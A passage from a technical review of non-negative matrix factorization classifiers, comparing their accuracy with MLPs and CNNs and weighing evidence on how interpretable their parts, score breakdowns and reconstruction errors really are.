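gives the right answer for all four inputs. An, Boussaid and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Layerwise Convexity of Rectifier Networks with Sign Constrained Weights*, proved that networks with two hidden layers can separate any disjoint sets of patterns if the weights in the second hidden layer and the output layer are negative. An autoencoder can instead allow negative weights only in its encoder. The decoder remains a readable list of parts, but the encoder is then as hard to read as any dense layer.

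A classifier with one output per class can avoid this limit without negative weights, because its decision depends on which score is larger. For XOR, let the score for "1" be $x_1 + x_2$ and the score for "0" be $\tfrac12 + 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. Neither score decreases when an input increases, yet the larger score always gives the correct answer. The theorem is therefore consistent with a result that Ayinde and Zurada attribute to Chorowski and Zurada, that non-negative weights with suitable negative biases can assign any labels to any set of points. One way is to choose a weighted sum that has a different value at each point. Each class score can then be an increasing function of that sum, and the difference between two increasing functions can change sign as often as the labels require.

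Comparing classes brings back the cancellation that non-negative weights were meant to remove. Ayinde and Zurada trace an image of a 2 through a small network with mostly non-negative weights, trained on the digits 1, 2 and 6. The network gives scores of 53.2 for "1", 61.1 for "2" and 55.4 for "6". Softmax turns these into a probability of 99.6% for "2", although the other two digits score almost as highly. To learn why the network scores "2" above "6", a reader has to subtract one set of output weights from the other, and the differences can be positive or negative.

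### Why iterative inference is different

A PFC block is not monotone even though all its weights are non-negative, because overlapping parts suppress one another during inference. In the earlier wet-lawn example, a wet roof lowered the amount of the sprinkler from $\tfrac13$ to zero.

The block's output can fall too, so the block can compute XOR. Add a third pixel that always equals 1, and use the four possible inputs as the parts:

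$$W_x = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_y = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

For the input $(1,1,1)$, the amounts must add up to 1 to match the third pixel. To match the first pixel, the amounts of the parts that light it must also add up to 1, so every part in use must light the first pixel. The same is true of the second pixel, and only the last part lights both, so the code is $(0,0,0,1)$ and the output is 0. For $(1,0,1)$, the dark second pixel rules out the last two parts, the code is $(0,1,0,0)$, and the output is 1. Brightening the second pixel therefore lowers the output from 1 to 0, although neither matrix has a negative entry.

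This extra power makes the weights harder to read in one respect. In a PFC block, a pixel can lower a label's score by strengthening a competing part, whereas in a single-pass network with non-negative weights it can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. A reader of a PFC block's weights therefore has to check which parts overlap as well as what each one looks like.

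## Accuracy of one layer and of stacked layers

A PFC block takes many more multiplications per image than an MLP with the same number of weights, so it would have few uses if it were also much less accurate. Vogel compared the two on three sets of small images with ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). One block was nearly as accurate as the MLP on MNIST and more accurate on the other two sets. Adding a second block did not consistently improve accuracy. The Bremen group reached much higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a stack of convolutional NMF layers, but their best network mixes the codes with signed weights between layers, so its deeper parts no longer add up to an image.

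### One block against an MLP

Both networks take each image as a list of pixel values, 784 for the two MNIST sets and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The MLP has one hidden layer of 300, 2,000 or 5,000 units, and the block has the same number of parts, so the two have almost the same number of weights, about 15.4 million for the largest CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly, averaged over five training runs for the MLP and three for each PFC block. "Rec." means that training included the reconstruction loss.

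| Data | Units or parts | MLP | NMF, rec. | NMF, no rec. | Semi-NMF, rec. | Semi-NMF, no rec. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 300 | 98.01 | 96.83 | 97.54 | 97.51 | 98.68 |
| MNIST | 2,000 | 98.26 | 97.78 | 98.14 | 98.47 | 98.84 |
| MNIST | 5,000 | 98.32 | 98.08 | 98.27 | 98.65 | 98.88 |
| Fashion MNIST | 300 | 88.07 | 88.62 | 88.24 | 88.60 | 89.77 |
| Fashion MNIST | 2,000 | 88.72 | 90.21 | 90.02 | 90.58 | 90.56 |
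| Fashion MNIST | 5,000 | 88.85 | 90.67 | 90.64 | 90.82 | 90.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 51.59 | 53.25 | 54.42 | 51.54 | 54.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 52.78 | 58.69 | 58.30 | 57.46 | 55.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 53.17 | 60.12 | 59.68 | 59.69 | 57.90 |

The version of the block with non-negative weights and a reconstruction loss should be the easiest to interpret, and Vogel uses it in most later experiments. On MNIST, it is less accurate than the MLP at every size. Each test set has 10,000 images. With 300 parts, the block misclassified 317 digits on average and the MLP misclassified 199. With 5,000 parts, the counts were 192 and 168, a difference that could be due to chance.

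On CIFAR-10, the block's lead over the MLP grows from 1.7 points at 300 units to 7.0 at 5,000, as the block gains 6.9 points and the MLP only 1.6. The block's extra computation may be one reason. Its inference steps make it behave like a deep network whose layers share their weights, while this MLP has only one hidden layer. Comparing the block with a deeper MLP would help separate the benefit of factorization from the benefit of more steps.

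Vogel worked with one graphics card and did little tuning. All the MLPs shared one learning rate and all the PFC blocks another. Every network minimized squared error, although classifiers more often use cross-entropy. In a separate MNIST comparison, an MLP with 2,600 units reached 97.91% and a PFC block of the same size reached 97.88%. That MLP did slightly worse than the 300-unit MLP in the table, so training settings or chance can evidently shift MNIST accuracy by a few tenths of a point. The PFC blocks' lead of six to seven points on CIFAR-10 is too large to be due to chance, but a better-tuned MLP might narrow it.

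### What the two constraints cost

The table shows the effect of changing each constraint while the other stays fixed. Vogel concludes that semi-NMF is generally slightly more accurate than NMF, but this depends on the dataset. Allowing negative weights raised accuracy in all six comparisons on MNIST, by 0.6 to 1.1 points, and in five of six on Fashion MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy in all six, by up to 2.5 points.

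The effect of the reconstruction loss depends on both the data and the number of parts. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy at every size, though less as the number of parts grew. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points (NMF) or 2.8 points (semi-NMF) with 300 parts, but raised accuracy with 2,000 or 5,000. This fits the earlier example in which a single part could either rebuild the images or tell them apart, since a layer with many parts can do both.

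Both constraints, non-negative weights and reconstruction of the input, help in the larger CIFAR-10 networks, perhaps by limiting overfitting. These networks have millions of weights but only tens of thousands of training images, and the constraints reduce their capacity to memorize those images. Comparing training and test accuracy would test this explanation.

In Vogel's experiments, the two constraints together lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points (MNIST with 300 parts) and raised it by up to 2.9 points (CIFAR-10 with 2,000 parts). Vogel ran into optimization difficulties when trying to train MLPs with non-negative weights, so every MLP in the table has weights of both signs.

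### Two blocks in a row

An MLP is useful partly because designers can stack it. To check that PFC blocks also train in a stack, Vogel built a residual network, in which the second block receives the original input modified by the first block's output. Residual networks usually add the two. Vogel subtracts:

$$x_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x - y_1)$$

Here $y_1$ is the first block's output, and the second block predicts the class from $x_2$. All weights are non-negative, and both blocks have a reconstruction loss. The relu is necessary because a non-negative factorization cannot reconstruct negative inputs.

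| Data | Parts per block | One block | Two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 300 | 96.83 | 97.81 |
| MNIST | 2,000 | 97.78 | 98.30 |
| MNIST | 5,000 | 98.08 | 98.09 |
| Fashion MNIST | 300 | 88.62 | 88.92 |
| Fashion MNIST | 2,000 | 90.21 | 89.89 |
| Fashion MNIST | 5,000 | 90.67 | 90.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 53.25 | 54.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 58.69 | 56.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 60.12 | 58.15 |

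Adding a second block raised accuracy on all three data sets when each block had 300 parts. With 2,000 or 5,000 parts, it lowered accuracy on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 by as much as 2.4 points. The two-block figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences mean little. Two blocks should have closer to three times as many weights as one block, rather than twice as many as Vogel states, because the first block has to output a whole image for the subtraction to work, while a single block outputs only ten class scores.

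Vogel tested whether the network would train without difficulty, and it did. The results give no reason to expect that depth alone would improve accuracy, at least in networks that ignore the layout of the pixels.

The subtraction also changes how one can read the parts. For any $x$ and $y_1$,

$$x = y_1 + x_2 - \mathrm{relu}(y_1 - x)$$

If the first block's output is nowhere brighter than the input, the last term is zero and the input is exactly $y_1 + x_2$. The second block approximates $x_2$ by a sum of its own parts, so the image is roughly a sum of non-negative pieces from both blocks. Where $y_1$ is brighter than the input, relu sets the difference to zero, so the second block gets no information about the excess. For example, with the input $(1,2,1)$, the outputs $y_1 = (1,1,0)$ and $y_1 = (3,1,0)$ both leave $x_2 = (0,1,1)$, but adding $x_2$ to $y_1$ recovers the input only in the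 first case.

Even when the sum is exact, the first block affects the label only by subtracting brightness from the second block's input. Suppose the second block stores the earlier parts $a = (1,1,0)$ with label A and $b = (0,1,1)$ with label B. Given the full input $(1,2,1)$, it would output both labels, but after the first block subtracts $(1,1,0)$, it outputs only B. A non-negative weight in the first block therefore acts as evidence against A. The reconstruction loss also doesn't make $y_1$ resemble the input, because that loss applies to $W_x h$ and the subtraction uses $W_y h$.

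### A convolutional stack

All of Vogel's image classifiers would do just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. A convolutional layer instead uses the image's layout. It applies the same small patterns at every position, so it has to learn an edge or a patch of fur only once. In the Bremen group's CNMF module, the parts are these small patterns, and the layer solves for how much of each part to place at each position to approximate the input.

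*Interleaving cortex-analog mixing improves deep non-negative matrix factorization networks* describes a stack of four such modules, which gradually reduces a crop of 28 by 28 pixels to a single position. The modules have 32, 64, 96 and 10 channels, where each channel holds the amounts of one part at all positions. The researchers compared this stack with an ordinary convolutional neural network (CNN) of the same layout, and also tested both networks with a 1×1 convolution added after each module. This extra layer multiplies the amounts of all parts at each position by the same matrix, whose entries may be positive or negative.

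The idea came from the brain, where connections between distant areas of the cortex are mostly excitatory and inhibition acts locally. In the group's model, the non-negative CNMF weights correspond to the long-range connections, and the signed 1×1 layers to local circuits in a cortical column.

The four networks reached these accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over five random starts:

| Module | Without mixing | With 1×1 mixing |
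|---|---|---|
| CNN | 81.0% | 83.2% |
| CNMF | 81.5% | 85.1% |

All four networks have fewer than 170,000 weights. The plain CNMF stack has about 152,500, a hundredth as many as Vogel's largest CIFAR-10 block, and is 21 percentage points more accurate. Part of the accuracy difference may come from training, because the group also trained the networks on randomly flipped, cropped and recoloured copies of the images. If the mixing layers keep the number of channels unchanged, they add about 14,400 weights.

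*Interleaving cortex-analog mixing improves deep non-negative matrix factorization networks* compares the best network with the plain CNN, which is 4.1 points less accurate but also lacks the mixing layers. When both networks have mixing layers, replacing the convolutions with CNMF modules raises accuracy by 1.9 points. Without mixing, the gain is 0.5 points, which is about the sampling error of an accuracy measured on 10,000 images. The group writes that plain CNMF networks do not consistently outperform CNNs on clean images, though they found them more robust to noise.

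To test whether the improvement came from the mixing layers alone, the researchers trained 100 variants of the network. They multiplied the number of channels by 1, 2, 4 or 8, and divided the channels of each type of layer into 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups that do not exchange information, which reduces the number of weights. The most accurate variant had nearly equal numbers of weights in its CNMF and 1×1 layers. The variants that were best for their size showed no general tendency toward more 1×1 weights.

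The group conclude that the CNMF modules are essential. The 100 variants suggest that giving either type of layer too little capacity lowers accuracy. But every variant contains both types, so comparing them cannot show that CNMF modules are better than ordinary convolutions in the same place. The evidence for that is the difference in accuracy between 85.1% and 83.2%. In an appendix, the group repeat the experiments on Fashion MNIST and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and write that the results confirm their conclusions.

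These networks are still far from matching the best image classifiers. EfficientNetV2, a family of large convolutional networks, has reached 99.1% on CIFAR-10. Its large version has 121 million weights, about 700 times as many as the CNMF networks, and benefits from earlier training on much larger data sets. The group leave open whether CNMF networks would remain competitive at that size.

### Why signed mixing helps and what it breaks

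According to the group, a CNMF module can only add contributions, and the 1×1 layer helps by subtracting some features from others. They also call NMF a fundamentally linear method that struggles with nonlinear relationships. This is true of the reconstruction, but the code is a nonlinear function of the input. As the XOR example showed, a value in the code can even fall when a pixel gets brighter. A more exact account starts from the next module's task, which is to reconstruct the code it receives.

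Suppose the first module finds two parts at some position, in the amounts $(4,3)$ for images of one class and $(3,4)$ for the other. If the next module has a single part and aims for a low squared error, its best choice is proportional to $(1,1)$. That part has the same amount in both cases, so the class is lost. Now insert the mixing step

$$z = \mathrm{relu}(Mh), \qquad M = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

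Mixing turns the two codes into $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The next module can use the part $(1,0)$, in amounts of 1 for the first vector and 0 for the second, and no other single part would rebuild the two vectors with a lower error. Mixing has removed what the classes share, so rebuilding the input no longer conflicts with telling the classes apart. This requires negative weights, because no matrix of non-negative weights can increase the angle between $(4,3)$ and $(3,4)$.

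The conflict is milder in a CNMF network than in this example, because backpropagation lets the labels shape the parts (see the section on training). But the inference steps still adjust every code to reconstruct the module's input well. An ordinary convolution can subtract features without mixing layers and doesn't have to reconstruct its input, which may be why adding those layers raised its accuracy by only 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for the CNMF stack.

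The price is the link between layers. If each layer factorizes the code of the layer below, then

$$x \approx W_1 h_1, \qquad h_1 \approx W_2 h_2 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad x \approx W_1 W_2\, h_2$$

and each column of $W_1 W_2$ is a picture of one second-layer part. With $a$ and $b$ as the columns of $W_1$, for instance, the second-layer part $(1,1)$ is the image $a + b = (1,2,1)$. Signed mixing breaks the chain, because the second module now approximates $\mathrm{relu}(Mh_1)$ instead of $h_1$. In the example, its part $(1,0)$ stands for an excess of one first-layer part over another. It has the same amount for the codes $(4,3)$, $(1,0)$ and $(9,8)$, which describe very different images, so there is no single picture to draw.

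Each CNMF module still represents its input as a sum of parts. In the first module the parts are pieces of the image, but in later modules they are combinations of mixed channels. The mixing matrices are as hard to interpret as any dense layer.

Even the CNMF stack without mixing is not an exact chain of sums, because batch normalization and then ReLU follow most layers. Batch normalization subtracts each channel's average and rescales the result. If a channel stays below its average, ReLU can therefore set it to zero before it reaches the next module.

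### Hierarchies that stay additive

An older line of work keeps the chain intact by putting nothing between the factors. These deep factorizations approximate the data by a product of several non-negative matrices,

$$V \approx W_1 W_2 \cdots W_L H$$

so parts at every level can be multiplied back down to pixels. Flenner and Hunter, in *A Deep Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Neural Network*, were motivated partly by how hard the features of deep networks are to interpret.

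Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning the Hierarchical Parts of Objects by Deep Non-Smooth Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, added a fixed smoothing matrix after each factor:

$$S = (1-\theta)\,I + \frac{\theta}{r}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$$

where $r$ is the number of parts in that layer and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Multiplying a code by $S$ moves every amount towards the average of all the amounts. With two parts and $\theta = 0.5$, the code $(1,0)$ becomes $(0.75, 0.25)$. To rebuild sharp images in spite of this blurring, the learned factors on both sides of $S$ have to become sparser. The method first factorizes the data, then factorizes the resulting code, and so on, and finally adjusts all the factors together to reduce the overall reconstruction error.

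On Lee and Seung's 2,429 face photographs, the first layer of a three-layer version learned mostly single pixels and outlines. When the later layers' parts were multiplied down to pixels, those in the second layer were edges and contours of noses, lips and eyebrows, and some in the third were whole facial features. Yu and colleagues found that the parts from a deep semi-NMF on the same photographs looked much less like pieces of faces, which they attribute to the negative weights.

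The experiments measured usefulness by clustering. Each one factorized photographs of two to ten people, grouped the photographs by their top-level codes, and compared the groups with the people's identities. The table gives the average accuracy on three face collections, with two layers in each deep method.

| Data | NMF | Non-smooth NMF, one layer | Deep semi-NMF | Deep non-smooth NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
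| ORL | 72.9% | 74.1% | 76.1% | 84.9% |
| JAFFE | 92.0% | 91.4% | 92.0% | 95.9% |
| Yale | 57.2% | 60.8% | 63.3% | 70.6% |

Yu and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximize this accuracy. Doing so requires knowing who is in each photograph, so all the figures are optimistic. When they varied the depth from one layer to five, accuracy rose until about three layers and then levelled off. They suspect that good settings become harder to find as layers are added.

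As in Burred and Cella's sound networks, the layers multiply out to a single non-negative matrix, so extra depth cannot improve the fit. Any benefit from depth must come from how the layers and the smoothing affect which solution is found. A CNMF stack with relu and signed mixing does not have this limit, since its layers don't multiply out to a single matrix.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalized Deep Non-negative Matrix Factorization Approach for SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, applied the additive approach to radar images of vehicles and ships. Pixel values in these images are never negative, and the researchers consider a sum of non-negative parts easier to check than the signed features of a CNN. Older deep factorizations often work layer by layer, so an early error carries over into every later factor. Zhang and colleagues instead update each factor to reduce the error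 of the whole product. If $A$ is the product of all factors to the left of $Z_i$ and $B$ the product of all factors to its right, the update is

$$Z_i \leftarrow Z_i \odot \frac{A^T V B^T}{A^T A\, Z_i\, B B^T}$$

The formula becomes Lee and Seung's rule for $H$ at the last factor, where $B$ is the identity matrix, and their rule for $W$ at the first, where $A$ is the identity matrix. The only nonlinearity is a tanh function that compresses the pixel values before the factorization, so the product $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_i$ still gives image-sized parts for layer $i$.

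With four layers and a separate classifier on the extracted features, the method recognized ten vehicle types in the MSTAR collection with 95.11% accuracy, or 97.40% when the images were larger. It reached 95.15% on four ship types from OpenSARShip. The strongest older deep factorization scored 94.74%, 97.17% and 94.90% on the same three tests. These margins of 0.2 to 0.4 points are small, since the standard deviation between runs was 0.17 to 0.60 points for the two methods.

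The better order of layer sizes depended on the amount of data. With 400 training images, layers of 256, 128, 64 and 32 features reached 86.2% accuracy, and the reverse order reached 84.1%. With 2,747 images, the reverse order was slightly better, at 95.1% against 94.7%. Both orders include a layer of 32 features, so the product of the layers can fit the images no better than an ordinary NMF with 32 parts.

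Zhang and colleagues' pictures of the parts are also less clear evidence of a hierarchy than those of Yu and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues say in one passage that the features become more abstract with depth, and in another that they become more concrete. The labels never influence the parts, because the classifier is applied only after the factorization. The accuracy tables compare the method only with other deep factorizations, so they don't show how much accuracy a fully additive hierarchy loses relative to a CNN on the same radar images.

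## What can be read from a trained classifier

To see why a PFC block labelled an image as a 3, one can look at its two weight matrices, which are the same for every image, and the code it inferred for that image. Together they show exactly how the block computed the class scores. It is less clear whether this account explains the label, and Vogel did not test whether people can use it.

### One score, term by term

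In a block trained on MNIST digits, each column of $W_x$ is a picture of one part, and the corresponding column of $W_y$ holds that part's weight for each of the ten digits. For a given image, the block computes the code $h$, the reconstruction $W_x h$ and the error $x - W_x h$. The error is also an image, positive where the parts fail to account for ink in the input and negative where they add ink that the input lacks.

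The score of class $c$ is row $c$ of $W_y$ times the code:

$$y_c = \sum_r W_y[c,r]\, h_r$$

The block adds no bias and applies no nonlinearity after this sum, so the terms add up to the score exactly. The reconstruction is also a sum of pieces, $h_r w_r$. We can therefore see how much ink each part accounts for and how much it adds to each score. If the weights are non-negative, no term can cancel another.

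As with single-pass networks, however, explaining the label means comparing class scores. Suppose a block finds three parts in an image of a 3:

| Part | Amount | Term for "3" | Term for "8" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right curve | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Lower right curve | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Left-hand stroke | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.92 | +0.08 |

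The two curves supply the whole score for "3" and add nearly as much to the score for "8". The faint stroke on the left affects the choice between the two digits more than either curve does, but a reader who looked only at the largest terms would miss it.

An MLP's score can be broken down just as exactly, because its last layer is also a weighted sum. But the breakdown has no corresponding picture, because a hidden unit's activity does not represent an amount of ink in the image.

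Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, obtained a similar breakdown for image classifiers that have no NMF layer. These classifiers score a class by multiplying the features at each position by a weight vector $v$ and averaging the results. Tan and colleagues first apply NMF to the features of images from that class to get a few parts, then find the weighted sum of those parts that is closest to $v$. They divide the remainder of $v$ among the parts, trying to keep the regions that each part highlights the same. The resulting pieces add up to $v$ exactly, so the classifier's predictions do not change. But a vector can be written as a sum of pieces in infinitely many ways, so an exact breakdown is not evidence that the pieces mean anything.

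### Deleting a part

Deleting a part that supplies half of a score often does not halve the score, because the remaining parts can replace some of the deleted part's contribution.

If the earlier part $a = (1,1,0)$ has label A and $b = (0,1,1)$ has label B, the image $(1,1,0)$ has the code $(1,0)$, so $a$ contributes 1 to the score for A, and the score for B is 0. Deleting $a$ and inferring the code again raises the best amount of $b$ from 0 to 0.5, because $b$ can still account for some of the middle pixel. The score for B also rises to 0.5, even though $a$'s term in that score was zero. If both parts had label A, the deletion would lower the score for A from 1 to 0.5, a drop half the size of $a$'s term.

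A formula gives the size of the difference. Suppose the remaining parts best rebuild the deleted part $w_r$ in the amounts $\beta_s$, which may be negative, where $s$ runs over the parts in use after the deletion. Inference then changes the amount of each of these parts by $h_r \beta_s$, and the score changes by

$$\Delta y_c = -h_r \Big( W_y[c,r] - \sum_{s} \beta_s\, W_y[c,s] \Big)$$

This is exact if the original reconstruction was perfect, no other part stops being used, and the remaining parts have a unique best code. The first term inside the brackets gives the part's own contribution, and the sum gives what its replacements contribute. If the deleted part shares no pixels with the others, every $\beta_s$ is zero and the effect of deletion equals the term.

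Deleting parts can also mislead. Suppose a block has two identical parts with the same class weights, and each supplies half of a score. Deleting either one leaves the score unchanged because the other's amount doubles, but deleting both removes the score entirely. In a layer with thousands of parts, deleting one at a time may make many useful parts look unimportant because they have near-duplicates. An inspector needs to know whether a reported importance comes from the breakdown or the deletion test, because the two measure different things.

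Fel's *CRAFT* (2022) measures importance in a third way. It factorizes the activations of a trained classifier, multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, and passes the altered reconstruction through the rest of the network. A concept's importance is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if all the other amounts were fixed. This measure, the total Sobol index, includes interactions between concepts in the later layers.

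CRAFT's index would add little to the breakdown for a single PFC block. The block's output is linear in the code, so for one image the index of each part is its squared term divided by the sum of all squared terms. Two terms of 3 and 1 would have indices of 0.9 and 0.1. CRAFT changes the amounts directly without inferring them again, so the index would also not reflect the rise of $b$ in the example.

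### From noisy digits to local pieces

The breakdown is useful only if a person can recognize the parts. Vogel trained a block with 100 parts on MNIST so that all would fit in one figure, and varied $\lambda$, the weight on the classification loss.

| $\lambda$ | Classification to reconstruction | Accuracy | Appearance of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 96.21% | Some resemble digits, but they look noisy |
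| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 95.21% | Digits or pieces of digits |
| 0.1 | 1 to 9 | 85.94% | More local pieces |

Moving from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the pictures cleaner but lowers accuracy by one percentage point, which is 100 more errors on the 10,000 test images. Moving from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers accuracy by another 9.3 points. Each accuracy comes from a single training run, so the first difference is less certain than the second.

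The model whose parts are most part-like is therefore by far the least accurate of the three. A layer with more parts might lose less accuracy, but Vogel did not test a larger layer.

Local pieces may also be harder to use in the breakdown. A part shaped like a 3 probably has a large weight for "3" and small ones elsewhere, so a reader can almost tell its class from the picture. A short stroke can appear in several digits, so its class weights may be spread over all of them, and a reader would then have to consider the whole combination of strokes to understand the label. Vogel shows the pictures in $W_x$ for these models but not the class weights needed to check this.

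Vogel described the parts from looking at the figure. A measure such as Hoyer's sparseness could have shown how local the parts became, and the reconstruction errors of the three models would have shown whether the loss in accuracy came with better reconstruction. Neither would show whether another training run finds the same parts, since a factorization is often not unique.

### Reconstruction as a warning

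An MLP trained on digits gives a digit label to any image, including a picture of a shoe. A PFC block does too, but it also produces a reconstruction that one can compare with the input. Vogel suggests using the reconstruction error as feedback on how well the block recognized its input.

To try this, Vogel gave the 100-part model trained with $\lambda = 0.5$ a batch of Fashion MNIST images. The block had to rebuild them from digits and pieces of digits, and it reconstructed them less accurately than handwritten digits. It also reconstructed some handwritten digits poorly, even though the model classifies about 95% of handwritten digits correctly.

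Vogel made this comparison by eye on two small batches. To use the error as a warning, one would need to turn it into a score, such as

$$\frac{\lVert x - W_x h \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

which divides by the brightness of the image so that bright images do not automatically score higher. With the parts $a$ and $b$, the familiar image $(1,1,0)$ scores 0 and the unfamiliar image $(1,0,1)$ scores two thirds. One would then choose a threshold and count how many unfamiliar images it catches and how many ordinary digits it flags by mistake. Vogel reports no such counts and no comparison with other detectors, such as one that flags images whose highest class score is low.

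Clothing is also an easy test because most items fill far more of the frame than a pen stroke, so a detector could probably separate the two collections by total brightness alone. Handwritten letters would be a harder test, because a block could rebuild many of them from the same strokes as digits.

A low error means only that some non-negative mixture of the parts comes close to the image. The image $(1,5,4)$ equals $a + 4b$, so the block rebuilds it perfectly even if nothing like it occurred in training. Adding a part to a block can never raise the lowest possible error, because the new part's coefficient can be zero. The warning may therefore weaken as layers grow, and it disappears if the parts include each individual pixel. Local strokes combine into more kinds of image than whole digits do, so parts that look better in a figure may make the warning less reliable.

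The reconstruction error also doesn't directly check the label, because the reconstruction depends on $W_x$ and the code but not on $W_y$. Swapping the labels of $a$ and $b$ in a trained block would leave every reconstruction unchanged, but images of either part alone would get the wrong label. Errors in the training data can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Vogel gave some MNIST digits wrong labels, but the images themselves were ordinary, so there was no reason to expect a block to reconstruct them badly.

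Ambiguous handwriting is another cause. A hastily written 4 with a closed top may consist entirely of strokes that the block has learned and still get the label 9. Vogel does not report a comparison of the errors on correctly and incorrectly classified test images, which would show how often a high error accompanies a wrong label.

### Too many parts to look at

Vogel's largest image classifiers have 5,000 parts, fifty times as many as the model in the figure. Looking at each part for five seconds would take about seven hours. Finding out which parts compete would mean considering 12.5 million pairs, though a computer could list the pairs that overlap most.

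For a single image, a reader only needs to inspect the parts in use. But Vogel does not report how many parts are used per image, and did not add a penalty to keep the number small. The usual shortcut is to show only the parts with the largest contributions, but research on part-prototype networks shows how this can fail. These networks compare patches of an image with stored patches from training images and combine the similarities into class scores.

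Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, point out that a part-prototype network can have 2,000 prototypes, too many for anyone to examine to understand one decision. They tested whether the ten most active prototypes could stand in for the full set by removing the others and checking whether the predicted class changed. ProtoPNet, the first network of this kind, needed relatively few prototypes to reach the same decisions. With ten prototypes, ProtoPool, a later design, made the same decision on only 12% of the bird photographs, so a list of its top ten would usually have described a different decision from the full network's. With 100 of its 202 prototypes, it made the same decision on 39%.

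The same test would be easy to run on a PFC block by keeping only the ten largest terms of each class score and checking whether the label changes. Inferring the code again with only those ten parts would be a stricter test, because they could then account for input that the removed parts had explained.

Designers can also limit the number of parts from the start. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) describe each image with at most 16 concepts from a dictionary of 1,024. A classifier using these descriptions reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, only slightly below the 83.4% reached with the original features. They also found the concepts more consistent from image to image than concepts tied to language, and a user study supported this. However, a small transformer processes the concepts before they reach the classifier, so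 the class scores are no longer simple sums over concepts.

### What people make of such explanations

Vogel supports the claim of better interpretability with pictures of weights and reconstructions, not with user studies or numerical measures. The most relevant evidence comes from other models that explain their predictions with prototypes or NMF concepts, and it is mixed. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of part-prototype models, concludes that these models are not yet a competitive alternative to post hoc explanation.

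People often recognize what a prototype shows but don't see the same thing in the image region matched to it. Davoodi and colleagues asked crowd workers whether prototypes, displayed as highlighted patches, showed relevant, identifying parts of a bird, car or animal. The workers accepted between 52% and 95% of them, depending on the method. But even for the best method, they judged that a prototype and its matched region in a new image showed the same thing only 43% of the time.

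The networks measure similarity between internal features, and two patches with similar features can look quite different. A PFC block that works directly on pixels should have less of this problem, because anyone can compare its reconstruction with the input. But if other layers come before the block, its parts are also patterns of features, and the same problem could occur.

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020) tested NMF concepts more directly. The researchers used NMF, clustering and principal component analysis (PCA) to extract concepts from trained image classifiers, and recruited 157 people. Each participant saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching explanation from five, so random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The table gives the average percentage of correct choices.

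| Classifier and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was clearly better than PCA in all three settings, which supports the idea that additive concepts are easier to recognize than signed ones. NMF's advantage over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Clustering assigns each observation to a single centre, which is much like a whole prototype, so the study only weakly supports preferring parts to prototypes.

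The participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their understanding. In the first setting, those who saw PCA concepts and those who saw NMF concepts both reported 78% confidence, although the PCA group was right only half as often.

Recognizing a concept is also easier than predicting how it will affect a model's output. In the experiments in *CRAFT*, participants studied a classifier's predictions alongside explanations, then predicted its output on new images. When the task was to discover a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves, participants with CRAFT's explanations were right 94% of the time, against 62% for those without explanations. For a classifier of leaves, the figures were 86% and 75%. When the task was to understand complicated failures in classifying two similar species of fox, participants with CRAFT's explanations did worse than those without, at 52% against 60%,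 and none of the other explanation methods helped much either.

Davoodi and colleagues also asked people to predict a model's decision from its ten most active prototypes. They were right 85% to 96% of the time for four of the five networks, and 49% of the time for ProtoPool. These figures make the explanations look better than they are, because the researchers used only images for which the top ten prototypes led to the network's usual decision, and they showed a class number beside each prototype. A participant could often succeed by tallying the class numbers without understanding the pictures.

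*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more favourable result for an agent that drives a simulated racing car. One group of 25 people saw prototypes, or typical situations, that explained the agent's decisions, and another 25 saw no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate when the agent would fail, without raising their overall confidence.

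For someone who relies on a classifier, spotting its mistakes matters more than agreeing with its correct answers. *HIVE* (2021) therefore proposed testing whether people can use an explanation to tell right predictions from wrong ones. In *EPIC* (2025), a study of prototype explanations for trained image classifiers, participants usually accepted correct predictions but had trouble identifying incorrect ones. The score breakdown of a PFC block could also lead people to accept incorrect predictions, because all its terms are positive, so every part listed counts in favour of the label. Showing how each term differs from the same term for the second-highest class might help, since those differences can be negative.

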